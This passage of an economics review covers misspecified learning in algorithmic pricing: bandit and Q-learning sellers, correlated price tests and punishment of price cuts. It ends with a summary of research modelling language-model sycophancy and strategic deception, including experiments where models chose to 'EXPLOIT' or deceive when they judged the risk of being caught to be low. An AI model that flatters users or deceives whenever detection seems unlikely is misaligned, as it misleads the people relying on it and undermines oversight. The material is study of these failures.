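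Watching a rival can also lower a seller's revenue. In another of Light and Wang's examples, seller 1 sells 100 − 10p1 + 9p2, where p1 and p2 are the two sellers' prices, and seller 2's demand has the same form. Seller 2 watches seller 1, but seller 1 ignores seller 2's prices and acts as if seller 2 will match 40% of any price change. Seller 1 charges about 11.74, seller 2 replies with about 10.28, and seller 1 earns 882. If seller 1 also watched its rival, both would charge the Nash price of about 9.09, and seller 1 would earn only 826. The mistake raises seller 1's revenue because its high price leads seller 2 to charge more too. Seller 2 gains even more from the mistake, earning about 1,057.

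When competition is weaker, the same kind of mistake can reduce a seller's earnings. If the 9 in the demand equation is changed to 4 and seller 1 acts as if its rival will follow half of any change, it earns 389.4, slightly less than the 390.6 it would earn by watching its rival.

These examples conflict with the two-by-two table only because they use different tests. Wu and Zeevi's independent tests cause no lasting upward bias in an oblivious seller's price, but the seller has to keep paying for them. Light and Wang's tests are correlated and shrink towards zero, so the bias remains but the cost of testing disappears.

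### Why independent tests can lead to different prices

When sellers test prices independently, they end up with high prices in Baek and colleagues' model and Nash equilibrium prices in Light and Wang's. In Wu and Zeevi's model, they can reach either outcome. The table compares the results for sellers who do not observe their rivals' prices.

| Tests | Data each seller uses | Long-run prices | Source |
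|---|---|---|---|
| Early phase only, independent | Whole record | Above Nash, if all start at similar prices on the same side of it | Baek and colleagues |
| Fading at equal rates, independent | Whole record | Differ between runs, mostly above Nash in simulations | Wu and Zeevi |
| Fading, with one seller testing far more, independent | Whole record | Close to Nash in simulations | Wu and Zeevi |
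| Constant, independent | Whole record | Nash, with a lasting cost | Wu and Zeevi |
| Fading, independent | Latest batch | Nash | Light and Wang |
| Fading, positively correlated | Latest batch | Above Nash | Light and Wang |

The results agree once we count the sellers' ordinary price changes as well as their tests. A seller that uses its whole record cannot distinguish its own tests from price changes that all sellers make together. A few of these joint changes can outweigh the tests if the seller tested only at the start, as happened to the sellers studied by Baek and colleagues, but if it keeps testing at a constant rate, the tests eventually outweigh the joint changes.

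Light and Wang's sellers avoid the problem without constant testing. They keep their base prices fixed during each batch, so the only price changes in the data they use are the tests. They discard the data from earlier batches, which removes the joint price moves. Nambiar and colleagues' single seller did something similar when it estimated the effect of price using only its random price changes.

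This weakens the case that modelling rivals is the dominant choice. An oblivious seller can reach the Nash price and let its tests fade if those tests are independent of its rivals' tests and it separates them from its other price changes. In the long run it would then do as well as an informed seller. The lasting loss in Wu and Zeevi's table therefore comes from combining an oblivious model with a regression on the whole record.

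Baek and colleagues also take the sellers' models as given, whereas Wu and Zeevi let sellers choose their own. Prices in a market of oblivious sellers can stay high as long as no seller switches models, even if switching would be profitable. An oblivious seller may never find out that a better model is available, because a profitable price cut can look like a loss in its records.

### How sellers test and watch prices in practice

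The assumption that prices change at the same time has some support. Light and Wang point out that Amazon limits how often sellers' software can send it requests, which encourages batched price updates. They cite Musolff, who found that repricing programs on Amazon often reset prices at night and reported signs that scheduled requests could overwhelm one such program. Many prices also change at once on sale days such as Black Friday.

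Sellers can update their prices at the same time without their tests being correlated. Two sellers that change prices at midnight have an A of zero if each raises or lowers its price on the toss of its own coin. The bias arises only if their prices tend to move in the same direction, as they might if a shared program started every client's discount at the same hour. Light and Wang do not measure A in real markets and leave that to future work.

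Equal testing schedules may be more common than Wu and Zeevi suggest. Sellers that buy the same program and keep its default settings could have identical schedules without agreeing to. If so, a mix of programs should bring prices closer to the competitive level. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports a similar effect in simulations of bandit algorithms, a different kind of pricing software. Prices fell when sellers using other algorithms joined a market of sellers that all used the same one.

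The share of sellers that ignore their rivals is harder to estimate. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a paper on independent pricing algorithms, cites a 2016 estimate that only 2.4% of sellers of best-selling products on Amazon used algorithms that took competitors' prices into account. That figure is old, and many of the remaining sellers may have set prices by hand after looking at what others charged, rather than using oblivious algorithms. Even a seller that tracks every competitor on Amazon may miss those on other websites and in local shops. Partial observation, which Wu and Zeevi leave out, is therefore probably more typical than either of their two types.

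It is also unclear whether sellers would all choose the same method if they compared the options. Light and Wang doubt that a seller could work out which rivals to watch or how often to test, because it would need to know the demand curve and what its rivals observe and test. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing* (2023) reports simulations in which a seller facing a rival that learned by trial and error often earned more with a simple fixed rule, such as undercutting the lowest price, than with a learning algorithm of its own. A fixed rule makes the market more predictable for the learning rival, whereas two sellers that experiment at once keep changing the conditions each is trying to learn.

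## Pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error

The oblivious sellers described so far fit a demand curve and charge the best price on it. Much pricing software doesn't use a demand curve. It tries different prices, records the profit from each, and charges the more profitable ones more often. Two sellers that use such software can still end up near the joint-monopoly price, even though it estimates no slope that an omitted variable could bias. This can happen because the software relies on an assumption that a rival can make false.

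### A score for every price

The simplest software of this kind is a *bandit algorithm*, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with several machines to choose from has to divide coins between those that have paid well and those that might pay better but have rarely been tried. In pricing, each price the seller could charge corresponds to one machine.

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, study sellers that use a well-known bandit algorithm, the *upper-confidence-bound* rule, or UCB. In period t it gives each price k the score

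average profit at price k + √(2 ln t / n_k),

where n_k is the number of times the seller has charged that price. The seller then charges the price with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for prices with little data. In period 1,000, for example, a price with 500 tries gets a bonus of 0.17 and a price with 20 tries gets 0.83, in a market where profits lie between 0 and 1. A price can therefore win because it has earned a lot or because the seller knows little about it.

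The rule eventually finds the best price for a seller without rivals, whatever the shape of the demand curve. This guarantee assumes that each price has a fixed average profit and that any other variation is random noise. If there is a rival, profit also depends on the rival's price, and the rule's model is misspecified because it treats that effect as noise.

As with a fitted line, the error is harmless if the two sellers' prices are unrelated. But if the rival tends to charge high prices when the seller does, the algorithm scores high prices under better conditions than low ones.

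### Clean tests lead to high prices

Hansen and colleagues simulated two sellers in a market with linear demand, where the Nash price is 0.40 and the joint-monopoly price is 0.80. Each seller chose among 91 prices, from 0.10 to 1.00, using a variant of UCB that also accounts for how much profits vary. Each run lasted two million periods, and the researchers analysed the last 1,000.

They varied how much a seller could learn from a single test by changing the noise in each period's profit. The noise was equally likely to take any value between −1/R and 1/R, where R is the signal-to-noise ratio. It is at most 0.1 in either direction at R = 10, but can reach 10 at R = 0.1, far more than the 0.144 a seller earns per period at the Nash price.

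| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price | Runs with prices less than a cent apart | Profit, as a share of the best possible against the rival's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 7% | 96% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% | 89% |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 64% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% | 81% |

The sellers end up near the Nash price when their tests are noisy and near the monopoly price when they are clean. Each seller thus makes a worse decision with better data. If both charge 0.75, each earns about 0.19, but either could earn 0.24 by alone cutting its price to 0.52.

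The noisiest results are weaker evidence about competition than they seem. Even if a seller spread its two million periods evenly over the 91 prices, noise on that scale would leave a standard error of about 0.04 in each average profit, nearly as large as the 0.048 difference in profit per seller between the Nash price and the monopoly price. A single owner of both products, which should have found 0.80, reached a median of 0.66 in this setting.

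Hansen and colleagues changed the algorithms to test whether the link between the two sellers' prices was responsible. They first used *epsilon-greedy* sellers, which charge a random price in 1% of periods and otherwise charge the price with the highest average profit so far. These sellers ended up charging 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. They then had one seller use UCB while the other instantly copied its price. This pair ended up charging the same prices as a single owner of both products.

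*Algorithmic Collusion* says in its abstract that the sellers' models "overestimate" price sensitivity, which would normally lead to lower prices. Its online appendix clarifies the term. If the two sellers' prices have always moved together, a seller that fits a line in the simulated market would estimate a slope of −0.3 instead of the true −0.9. The estimate is too high because −0.3 is greater than −0.9, but it makes demand look less sensitive to price than it is.

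### How two algorithms stay in step

The two sellers' prices match, which is surprising because only the market connects them. Hansen and colleagues explain the match with a theorem for two prices and no noise. If the two prices in their simulated market are 0.8 and 0.4, each seller earns 0.192 when both charge the high price and 0.144 when both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.24 and the other sells nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller earns more by charging the low price whatever its rival does, yet both earn more if both charge the high price.

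UCB tries every price once before it tries any price twice, so each seller charges both prices in the first two periods. If the sellers try them in the same order, each records 0.192 for the high price and 0.144 for the low one. If they try them in opposite orders, each records 0 for the high price and 0.24 for the low one. Either way, the two sellers have identical records. From then on, a seller's record fully determines its next price, so the sellers charge the same price as each other in the third period and every period after.

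From then on, each seller charges the low price only when its rival does too, so the low price always earns 0.144 and the high price always earns 0.192. If the sellers first tried the prices in opposite orders, the low price looks better at first because it earned 0.24 on its first try, while the high price earned 0. Once each seller has tried each price seven times, the high price has the better average. The growing bonus still makes both sellers return to the low price from time to time. With these profits, they charge it in about 1% of the first million periods, and by the theorem this share goes to zero.

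By then each seller has charged the low price thousands of times and correctly recorded its profit each time. But since the first two periods it has never charged the low price alone, so it does not learn that undercutting a rival at 0.8 would raise its profit by a quarter.

Noise breaks the pattern by giving the sellers different records. They then test the low price at different times, and each sees how well that price does against a high-priced rival. Once both charge the low price, returning to the high one raises a seller's profit only if both return together, which is unlikely when their records differ. Hansen and colleagues leave open how much noise this takes. In further simulations, prices stayed between 0.44 and 0.53 when the noise grew over time, whereas shrinking noise produced high prices in most settings. They conclude that tests matter most early on, when each seller has little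 data.

### Prices on Amazon

If this happens in real markets, the prices of competing sellers should move together most closely where demand is steady. Hansen and colleagues looked for this in prices that Chen, Mislove and Wilson had collected from Amazon every 25 minutes during parts of 2014 and 2015. For each of 830 products, they calculated the correlation between the prices of the two most prominent sellers. The correlations clustered around 0 and around 1, as in the simulations.

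The data do not include sales, so the researchers used day-to-day variation in new product reviews as a stand-in for noise in demand. The quarter of products with the steadiest reviews differed from the rest in two ways. The top two sellers' prices were more closely correlated, and they were higher relative to the prices of the product's other sellers.

Software that follows a rival's price does not seem to explain the correlations. When neither seller appeared to use such software, the median correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.22 when one did and 0.14 when both did. But two sellers that buy from the same wholesaler would also change their prices together, however they set them. Hansen and colleagues could not observe the sellers' algorithms, costs or demand, so they do not claim that their mechanism is the only explanation.

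### How much randomness is enough

Epsilon-greedy sellers reached the Nash price and UCB sellers did not, although both ignore rivals. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, trace the difference to how often the sellers happen to make the same choice. They scale profits in the prisoner's dilemma so that a lone undercutter earns 1 and its rival earns 0. Let vH be what each seller earns if both charge the high price and vL what each earns if both charge the low one. Let sH be the share of a seller's high-price periods in which its rival also charged the high price, and define sL in the same way for the low price. The seller's records then show

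average profit at the high price = vH × sH

average profit at the low price = vL × sL + 1 × (1 − sL).

The high price therefore looks better whenever

vH × sH + (1 − vL) × sL > 1.

If the sellers' choices are unrelated, sH and sL add up to one. The left-hand side is then a weighted average of two numbers below one, so the low price always looks better. If the sellers always match, sH and sL are both one and the high price always looks better. In the example above, vH is 0.8 and vL is 0.6, so if sH and sL are equal, the sellers have to match in more than five periods out of six for the high price to look better.

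Douglas and colleagues use this condition to compare three kinds of algorithm. Epsilon-greedy sellers that never stop making random choices always end up preferring the low price. Other algorithms that keep making random choices indefinitely also end up preferring it, provided that both sellers' probabilities of choosing each price converge.

If the randomness fades, either outcome is possible. When sellers choose at random for a fixed number of periods and then commit to the price with the better average, the chance that both commit to the high price falls exponentially with the length of the trial. A slow decline in random choices does not prevent high prices as reliably. If both sellers soon find that the low price earns more, they charge it together for a long time, and its average profit falls towards vL. They try the high price only in random tests, and when the randomness fades slowly,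 only about a quarter of these tests coincide with a test by the rival, so the average profit at the high price is about vH/4. If vL is lower than vH/4, both sellers tend to move to the high price, and early competition leads to high prices later. In the example, vL is 0.6 and vH/4 is 0.2, so the sellers would probably stay at the low price.

Two sellers that use the same algorithm without any randomness always end up preferring the high price. For UCB this holds even if the sellers break ties at random, as long as the bonus for uncertainty is large enough. Sellers that differ sometimes reach the high price too. When Douglas and colleagues gave two UCB sellers different bonuses, 41% of 73,000 simulations ended at the high price. When one seller started up to 99 periods before the other, 38% of 71,000 did. In these cases, small changes in the profits or settings could reverse the outcome,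 so a regulator would find it hard to predict.

A seller has little reason to choose an algorithm that never stops setting some prices at random, because in a stable market without rivals those random prices keep wasting money. UCB avoids that waste, but only because it assumes a stable market. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a proof that no algorithm without randomness can keep its average regret low in every environment. An opponent who can predict the seller's next choice can make that choice earn nothing and every other choice earn 1. A real rival is rarely so hostile, but the proof shows that UCB's guarantee of low regret depends on its false assumption about the market.

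### Bandits that reach the Nash price

Some bandit algorithms reach the Nash price even though they ignore rivals. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner prove this for *mean-based* algorithms, which rarely charge a price if another would have earned clearly more, on average, against the prices rivals charged in all past periods.

The proof works by ruling out prices step by step. In the example market from the earlier sections, a seller's best reply to a price of p is 0.5 + 0.25p. If no seller can charge more than 1, every best reply lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Whatever the rival does, a price of 0.9 earns less than a price of 0.75, so a mean-based seller gradually stops charging 0.9. Once both sellers stay between 0.5 and 0.75, every best reply lies between 0.625 and 0.69, which rules out more prices. The range keeps shrinking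 around the Nash price of 0.667. If the sellers choose from a finite list of prices, they end up at the Nash price or the one next to it.

A seller that sees only its own profit cannot observe what other prices would have earned. Exp3, a mean-based algorithm, estimates these profits by choosing prices at random and dividing each profit it earns by the probability with which it chose that price. On average, this evaluates every price over the same periods, which avoids UCB's error of favouring prices that it tested when the rival happened to charge a lot.

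Bichler and colleagues also simulated algorithms that their proof does not cover, including a version of Exp3 that never stops exploring, epsilon-greedy, and Thompson sampling, in which the seller draws a plausible profit for each price from its current beliefs and charges the price with the highest draw. In five two-seller markets, these three all ended close to the Nash price. Only UCB playing against itself kept prices high, though the outcome varied widely from run to run. The effect was much weaker with more than three sellers.

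Leaving the rival out of the seller's model therefore leads to high prices only if the seller also chooses its price tests in a way that links them to the rival's, and then compares prices as if the link did not exist.

### Q-learning and the punishment of price cuts

Bandit algorithms that see only their own profits cannot threaten a rival that cuts its price. Many studies of algorithmic pricing use a different method, *Q-learning*, which can base its price on what rivals charged before. The software keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a. The entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking that action in that situation. After each period, the software updates one entry:

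new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation].

Here α determines how fast new results replace old ones, and δ is the weight on future profits. The software usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes takes a random one. Q-learning finds the best policy if the environment follows fixed rules and the software explores enough. A rival that is also learning violates the first condition, so this is another case of a misspecified model.

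Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning sellers compete. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous period, so its table held a value for each price in each of 225 situations, or 3,375 entries. The sellers chose at random at first, then less and less often. Nearly all runs settled on prices that gave the sellers between 70% and 90% of the extra profit a joint monopoly would earn over Nash pricing. The figure was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

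To find out what kept prices high, the researchers waited until the strategies had settled, then forced one seller to cut its price for one period. The other seller cut its own price in the next period. Both then raised their prices step by step, usually returning to their original levels within five to seven periods. With the rival's reaction included, the cut lowered the first seller's discounted profits in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% to 4%.

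After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices even further. This makes sense as a punishment, but would not be expected from a system that simply drifts back to its resting point after a disturbance. The sellers had learned it by trial and error, since nobody had programmed them to collude and they could not communicate.

### Telling a threat from an error

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. Hansen and colleagues' UCB sellers do not collude by this definition, because their high prices result from wrong estimates of what a lower price would earn. Correcting those estimates would give the sellers a reason to cut prices, which colluding sellers lack because a cut would be punished.

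The forced price cut is the most direct way to tell the two apart, but only if the researcher first stops both algorithms from learning. A UCB seller whose rival keeps undercutting it will also lower its price eventually, which looks like retaliation but happens only because its recorded average profit at the high price has fallen.

A second test holds one seller's strategy fixed, including any punishment, and calculates the other's best reply. Calvano and colleagues found that both sellers played exact best replies in about half the runs of their main experiment, and that on average they fell short of the best possible profit by only 0.2%. In Hansen and colleagues' least noisy markets, sellers fell short by 19%, measured against a rival whose prices do not react.

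The third test removes the sellers' memory or their concern for the future. A seller with no memory cannot punish a price cut, and a seller that puts no weight on the future is not deterred by punishment. If prices stay high anyway, threats cannot be the cause. When Calvano and colleagues reduced δ, the weight on the future, to 0.35, the sellers' share of the extra monopoly profit fell from 85% to 16%. Up to 12 points of that 16% could come from the coarse list of prices. Sellers without memory also ended up close to the Nash price. By contrast, in a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learning firms that chose how much to produce restricted output even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign that those firms had failed to learn the best strategy.

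Several other studies find high prices where threats are impossible. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compares software that learns only from the price it charged with software that also works out what other prices would have earned. It reports that when neither type puts any weight on future profits, the first can come close to monopoly prices, while the second prices competitively if it works out perfectly what other prices would have earned. An earlier paper by the same team, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), found that building some simple economic reasoning into the first type also changes its prices substantially. Prices are high in these cases because of what the software fails to learn about prices it did not charge.

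Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* that their algorithms try prices at random, while those that Asker and colleagues studied do so mechanically. Calvano's group maintains that, with random exploration, software that learns only from its own price does learn to punish. This fits the evidence from bandits, where predictable tests also cause the sellers' errors to become correlated.

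Random tests do not always prevent such errors. Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), study Q-learning sellers that experiment independently in a prisoner's dilemma. While both charge the high price, each learns how much that price earns against a high-priced rival. Eventually one seller tries the low price at random, finds that undercutting is more profitable, and switches to it. Its rival soon follows. With both charging the low price, its estimated value falls, while the estimate for the high price barely changes because neither seller tries it often. When the low price no longer looks better, both can return to the high one at about the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the estimates "spontaneous coupling". *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes their result as alternating periods of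 high and low prices, which occur when the sellers make a moderate share of their choices at random.

This seems to conflict with Douglas and colleagues' proof that permanently random sellers end up at the low price. The results probably differ because the sellers in the proof average profits over the whole record, so a few recent periods eventually make little difference. A Q-learning seller with a fixed α gives old results less and less weight, so its estimates can keep rising and falling with its rival's.

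Too little exploration can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) reports Abada and Lambin's finding that learning algorithms with too little memory to make threats could still reach high prices if their ability to explore was limited. In this line of work, prices become competitive when the algorithms explore enough.

Calvano and colleagues have good evidence that their sellers learned to punish price cuts, but high prices in another experiment do not show that its sellers did the same. The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' experiment also learned slowly, taking about 850,000 periods to settle with typical settings. At one price change every ten minutes, the reported average for Amazon products in 2018, that would take 16 years. Hansen and colleagues' two million periods would take 38 years. A company could train its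 software in a simulated market instead, but Eschenbaum and colleagues found that learned collusion broke down when they moved the algorithms to a different market from the one they had trained in.

### High prices with neither threats nor errors

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that high prices can arise without threats or a failure to optimise. In their model, one seller first installs an algorithm whose average regret goes to zero. The other then chooses the prices that earn it the most against that algorithm, and these prices need not respond to anything the first seller does.

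Suppose a single customer buys from whichever seller is cheaper and will pay up to 1. Seller 2 charges 1 in 55% of periods and 0.5 in the rest, at random. Seller 1's algorithm learns to charge just under 1 and sell only when seller 2 charges 1, because this earns about 0.55 per period on average, whereas charging just under 0.5 and always making the sale would earn about 0.5. Seller 2 makes the sale in the other 45% of periods, at 0.5. The customer therefore pays about 0.78 on average, although competition between two sellers with no costs should bring the price close to zero.

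Seller 1's price is a good reply to what seller 2 does, and seller 2 never punishes anyone. Seller 2 benefits because it knows how seller 1's software will respond to a fixed mix of prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that both sellers earn at least a fixed fraction of the monopoly revenue in markets like this one. The proven fractions are small, but their numerical results suggest prices reach at least about 74% of the monopoly price.

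Brown and MacKay have recommended that regulators stop pricing algorithms from basing prices on those of competitors. Such a rule would prevent the punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed. But UCB sellers never use a competitor's price, and seller 2 in the example does not need to, so the rule would not require either to change.

### Petrol stations and language models

Some of the best-known evidence from a real market comes from Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. According to Douglas and colleagues' summary, where two stations competed, prices rose when both used algorithms, which suggests that the interaction between the algorithms affects prices.

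A researcher cannot tell from prices alone what that interaction was. The stations' software may have learned to punish price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues' sellers did. It may also have tested prices in step, or followed the other station's price under a fixed rule. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to see the software or cut one station's price and watch how the other reacts. A quick response could still come from a rule that someone wrote into the software, so the researcher would also need to know whether the software had learned to respond that way.

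Sellers can also let a language model set their prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite two experiments from 2024 in which language models behaved anti-competitively. Fish and colleagues found price fixing between models that competed on price, and Lin and colleagues found that models competing on quantity divided markets between them. Unlike a bandit algorithm, a language model has been trained on text about price wars and cartels before it sets its first price, so it may act as if rivals will retaliate without ever having observed retaliation. High prices could then result from this prior assumption, which could be wrong for the market the model is in.

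## A language model that cannot tell approval from accuracy

Developers train most chat assistants partly on people's opinions of their answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then makes the assistant more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Assistants trained this way often agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth, which is called *sycophancy*.

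Xu and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Traps* that sycophancy can be mislearning. In their theory, an assistant's model of what people approve of cannot represent accuracy and agreement separately.

### One number for two approval rates

Suppose a user holds a false belief. The assistant can flatter the user by agreeing or honestly correct the mistake, and it then sees only whether the user approves. The true approval rates are pS for flattery and pH for honesty. The assistant's model has one parameter, θ, which is the probability that users approve of flattery. The probability that they approve of honesty is fixed at 1 − θ. The assistant can therefore believe that users prefer flattery or that they prefer honesty, but not that they usually approve of both or usually disapprove of both.

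Under this model, approval of a flattering answer and disapproval of an honest one are the same evidence, since each has probability θ. The other two outcomes each have probability 1 − θ. The assistant therefore treats its whole record as flips of one coin. If m is the share of outcomes that favour flattery, the part of the Kullback-Leibler divergence that depends on θ is

−m log θ − (1 − m) log(1 − θ),

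which is smallest at θ = m. An assistant that flatters in a share s of its conversations thus has the best fit

θ = s pS + (1 − s)(1 − pH).

It flatters if θ is above one half and is honest if θ is below.

Suppose users approve of 80% of honest answers and 60% of flattering ones. Then θ = 0.2 + 0.4s, which is above one half when the assistant flatters more than 75% of the time. An assistant that always flatters arrives at θ = 0.6. It gets the 60% approval it expects, and it keeps flattering because it expects honest answers to get only 40%, when they would actually get 80%. An assistant that always answers honestly arrives at θ = 0.2, correctly expects 80% approval, and stays honest. Always flattering and always answering honestly are both Berk-Nash equilibria.

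A little experimenting does not stop the assistant from flattering users. If it answers honestly one time in ten, users approve of 80% of those answers, but θ falls only to 0.56. This is because the assistant has to fit both approval rates with one number, and nine-tenths of its data comes from flattery.

Suppose users approve of 40% of honest answers and 30% of flattering ones, so that θ = 0.6 − 0.3s. After a long run of flattery, θ is 0.3 and the assistant switches to honest answers, but after a long run of honesty, θ is 0.6 and it switches back. An assistant that learns from its whole record keeps switching, and its share of flattery approaches one third, where θ is 0.5. Nyarko's monopolist switches between prices in much the same way, but it correctly forecasts its average revenue, whereas the assistant expects 50% approval and gets about 37%.

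### Behaviour that can last without settling

In the second example, neither answer is an equilibrium by itself, yet the assistant keeps giving both. Xu and colleagues cover such cases with *Berk-Nash rationalisability*, which Esponda and Pouzo (2025) introduced in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*. A set of actions is self-justifying if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the data from some mixture of actions in the set. An action is rationalisable if it belongs to such a set.

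The rationalisable actions are those left after removing every action that no such belief supports, then repeating the process with what remains until no more can be removed. Esponda and Pouzo proved that every action a learner takes infinitely often is rationalisable, whether or not its behaviour settles. If only one action is rationalisable, behaviour converges to it. For example, with approval rates of 80% for honesty and 30% for flattery, θ lies between 0.2 and 0.3 whatever the assistant does, so flattery is removed in the first round. Xu and colleagues call a system safe if none of its rationalisable actions is unsafe.

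The approval model has four main regions:

| True approval rates | One-parameter assistant | Assistant that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty above 50%, flattery below | Honest | Honest |
| Flattery above 50%, honesty below | Flatters | Flatters |
| Both above 50% | Settles on either, depending on its history | Gives the answer with the higher rate |
| Both below 50% | Keeps switching | Gives the answer with the higher rate |

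An assistant that knows both approval rates is honest whenever honesty earns more approval, which is the case for half of all possible pairs of rates. The one-parameter assistant is certain to end up honest for only a quarter of all pairs. Xu and colleagues conclude that users or reward models must not only reward honesty more than flattery but also disapprove of flattery more often than not.

This comparison favours the better-informed assistant because it knows the rates from the start. An assistant that estimates the two rates separately still has to learn them. If it starts out believing that honesty earns 40% approval and flattery 60%, and never tries honesty, it too will flatter forever. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, as with the commuter's belief about the bridge. Occasional honest answers would correct this assistant, whereas the one-parameter assistant would have to answer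 honestly in more than a quarter of its conversations.

The one-parameter model also has no inherent bias towards flattery. Suppose users approve of 80% of flattering answers and 60% of honest ones. An assistant with accurate estimates of both rates will flatter, but a one-parameter assistant that starts out honest will stay honest. The theory can explain why real assistants tend to be too agreeable rather than too blunt only if people favour agreement or the assistant already flatters when learning begins.

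Xu and colleagues apply the same equations to hallucination, in which a language model confidently states something false. They replace flattery with a fluent falsehood and honesty with a truthful but less polished answer.

### A separate model of deception

For strategic deception, Xu and colleagues use a model in which the system misjudges a risk. It can act honestly for a sure payoff VH, or deceive and receive VS if it succeeds and VF if someone catches it. It knows these payoffs but has to learn the risk of getting caught. Deception looks worthwhile if the system's estimate of that risk is below

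(VS − VH)/(VS − VF).

With payoffs of 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and −100 for failed deception, deceiving has the higher expected payoff when the risk of failure is below 45%. The system can consider only a limited range of values for this risk. If it deceives, the best-fitting value is the one in that range closest to the true risk. If it never deceives, every value in the range fits equally well.

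Suppose the true risk is 80%. If a system's model allows only risks of 10% or less, its estimate settles at 10%. It calculates an average gain of 80 from each deception and keeps deceiving, even though it actually loses 60 on average. If the model instead allows only risks of 90% or more, the system never deceives, even if the true risk is zero.

A system that considers risks from 10% to 60% is less predictable. If it keeps deceiving, its estimate rises to 60% and it stops. If it is always honest, its data never contradict an optimistic estimate of the risk, so deception remains rationalisable. Even so, a Bayesian learner that remembers everything can deceive only a finite number of times here, because endless deception would teach it that deceiving is not worth the risk. Rationalisability therefore limits what can happen in the long run, but some of the long-run behaviour it allows never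 occurs.

This case can arise without a wrong model. If the true risk were 50%, it would lie within the system's range, and the uncertainty would come from a lack of data.

### Experiments on six model families

To test the theory, Xu and colleagues had six language models play repeated games: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In total, they ran more than 30,000 trials with over 1.5 million interactions. They put the results of the last ten rounds in each prompt, without training the models, and treated the model's response to this history as a form of Bayesian updating.

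In the sycophancy game, a simulated user states something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chooses between AGREE and CORRECT. The prompt tells the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1 and to check the history for what the environment really rewards. The score is random, with one probability of scoring 1 for agreeing and another for correcting. The researchers tried a 10 × 10 grid of these probabilities, with ten runs of 50 rounds at each point. They measured how often the model agreed in the last fifth of each run and how often it switched.

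When correcting was usually rewarded and agreeing usually was not, the median rate of agreement was close to zero for all six models. When the rewards were reversed, the models almost always agreed. Results varied widely when both responses or neither were usually rewarded, and switching was most common when neither was. This pattern roughly matches the predicted regions.

The deception game used the payoffs above, with the actions labelled EXPLOIT and REPORT. Xu and colleagues varied the true risk from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps, again with ten runs of 50 rounds, and measured how often the model chose EXPLOIT in the last 20 rounds of each run. They set the models' beliefs through prompts. One described an optimistic hacker who puts the risk below 10% and rarely changes this estimate, even after failures. Another described a cautious researcher who puts it above 90%. A third told the model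 to use the observed frequency but keep its estimate between 10% and 60%.

The optimistic models nearly always chose EXPLOIT, even when failure was certain. The cautious ones almost never did, even when there was no risk. Models with the third prompt chose it less often as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely when the risk was above 45%.

### What the games leave open

The deception results mainly show that the models followed their instructions. A model told to expect success and disregard failures will keep choosing EXPLOIT whether or not it has any inner range of beliefs, so the experiment cannot show that training gives language models such a range.

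The sycophancy game gives the models more freedom, but an ordinary learner could produce the same patterns. The box plots pool all the results in each region. In the region where both answers are usually rewarded, honesty is rewarded more at some points and flattery at others. A model that always chose the answer with the higher reward would therefore also produce a wide spread of agreement rates.

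Frequent switching is evidence against a model knowing both approval rates, but a very simple rule can produce it. Suppose a model repeats an answer that won approval and changes its answer otherwise. It switches in about 65% of rounds when the approval rates are 30% and 40%, and in about 27% when they are 60% and 80%. This rule produces more switching in the region where Xu and colleagues found the most, without using the parameter θ.

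A history with both flattering and honest answers would be a better test. Suppose that, of the last ten answers, eight were flattering and six of those won approval, while two were honest and both won approval. The one-parameter assistant has θ = 0.6 and flatters. An assistant that tracks the two rates separately compares 75% approval for flattery with 100% for honesty and chooses honesty.

Language models also have habits in such games that are unrelated to flattery. According to *When Greedy Wins* (2025), they tend to exploit known rewards and explore too little. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 changed their choice after only about 3% of losses when the two options were equally good and the models' output had little randomness. This rigidity could lock a model into flattery when both answers are usually rewarded.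 Xu and colleagues, however, observed frequent switching, and the difference suggests that behaviour in these games depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

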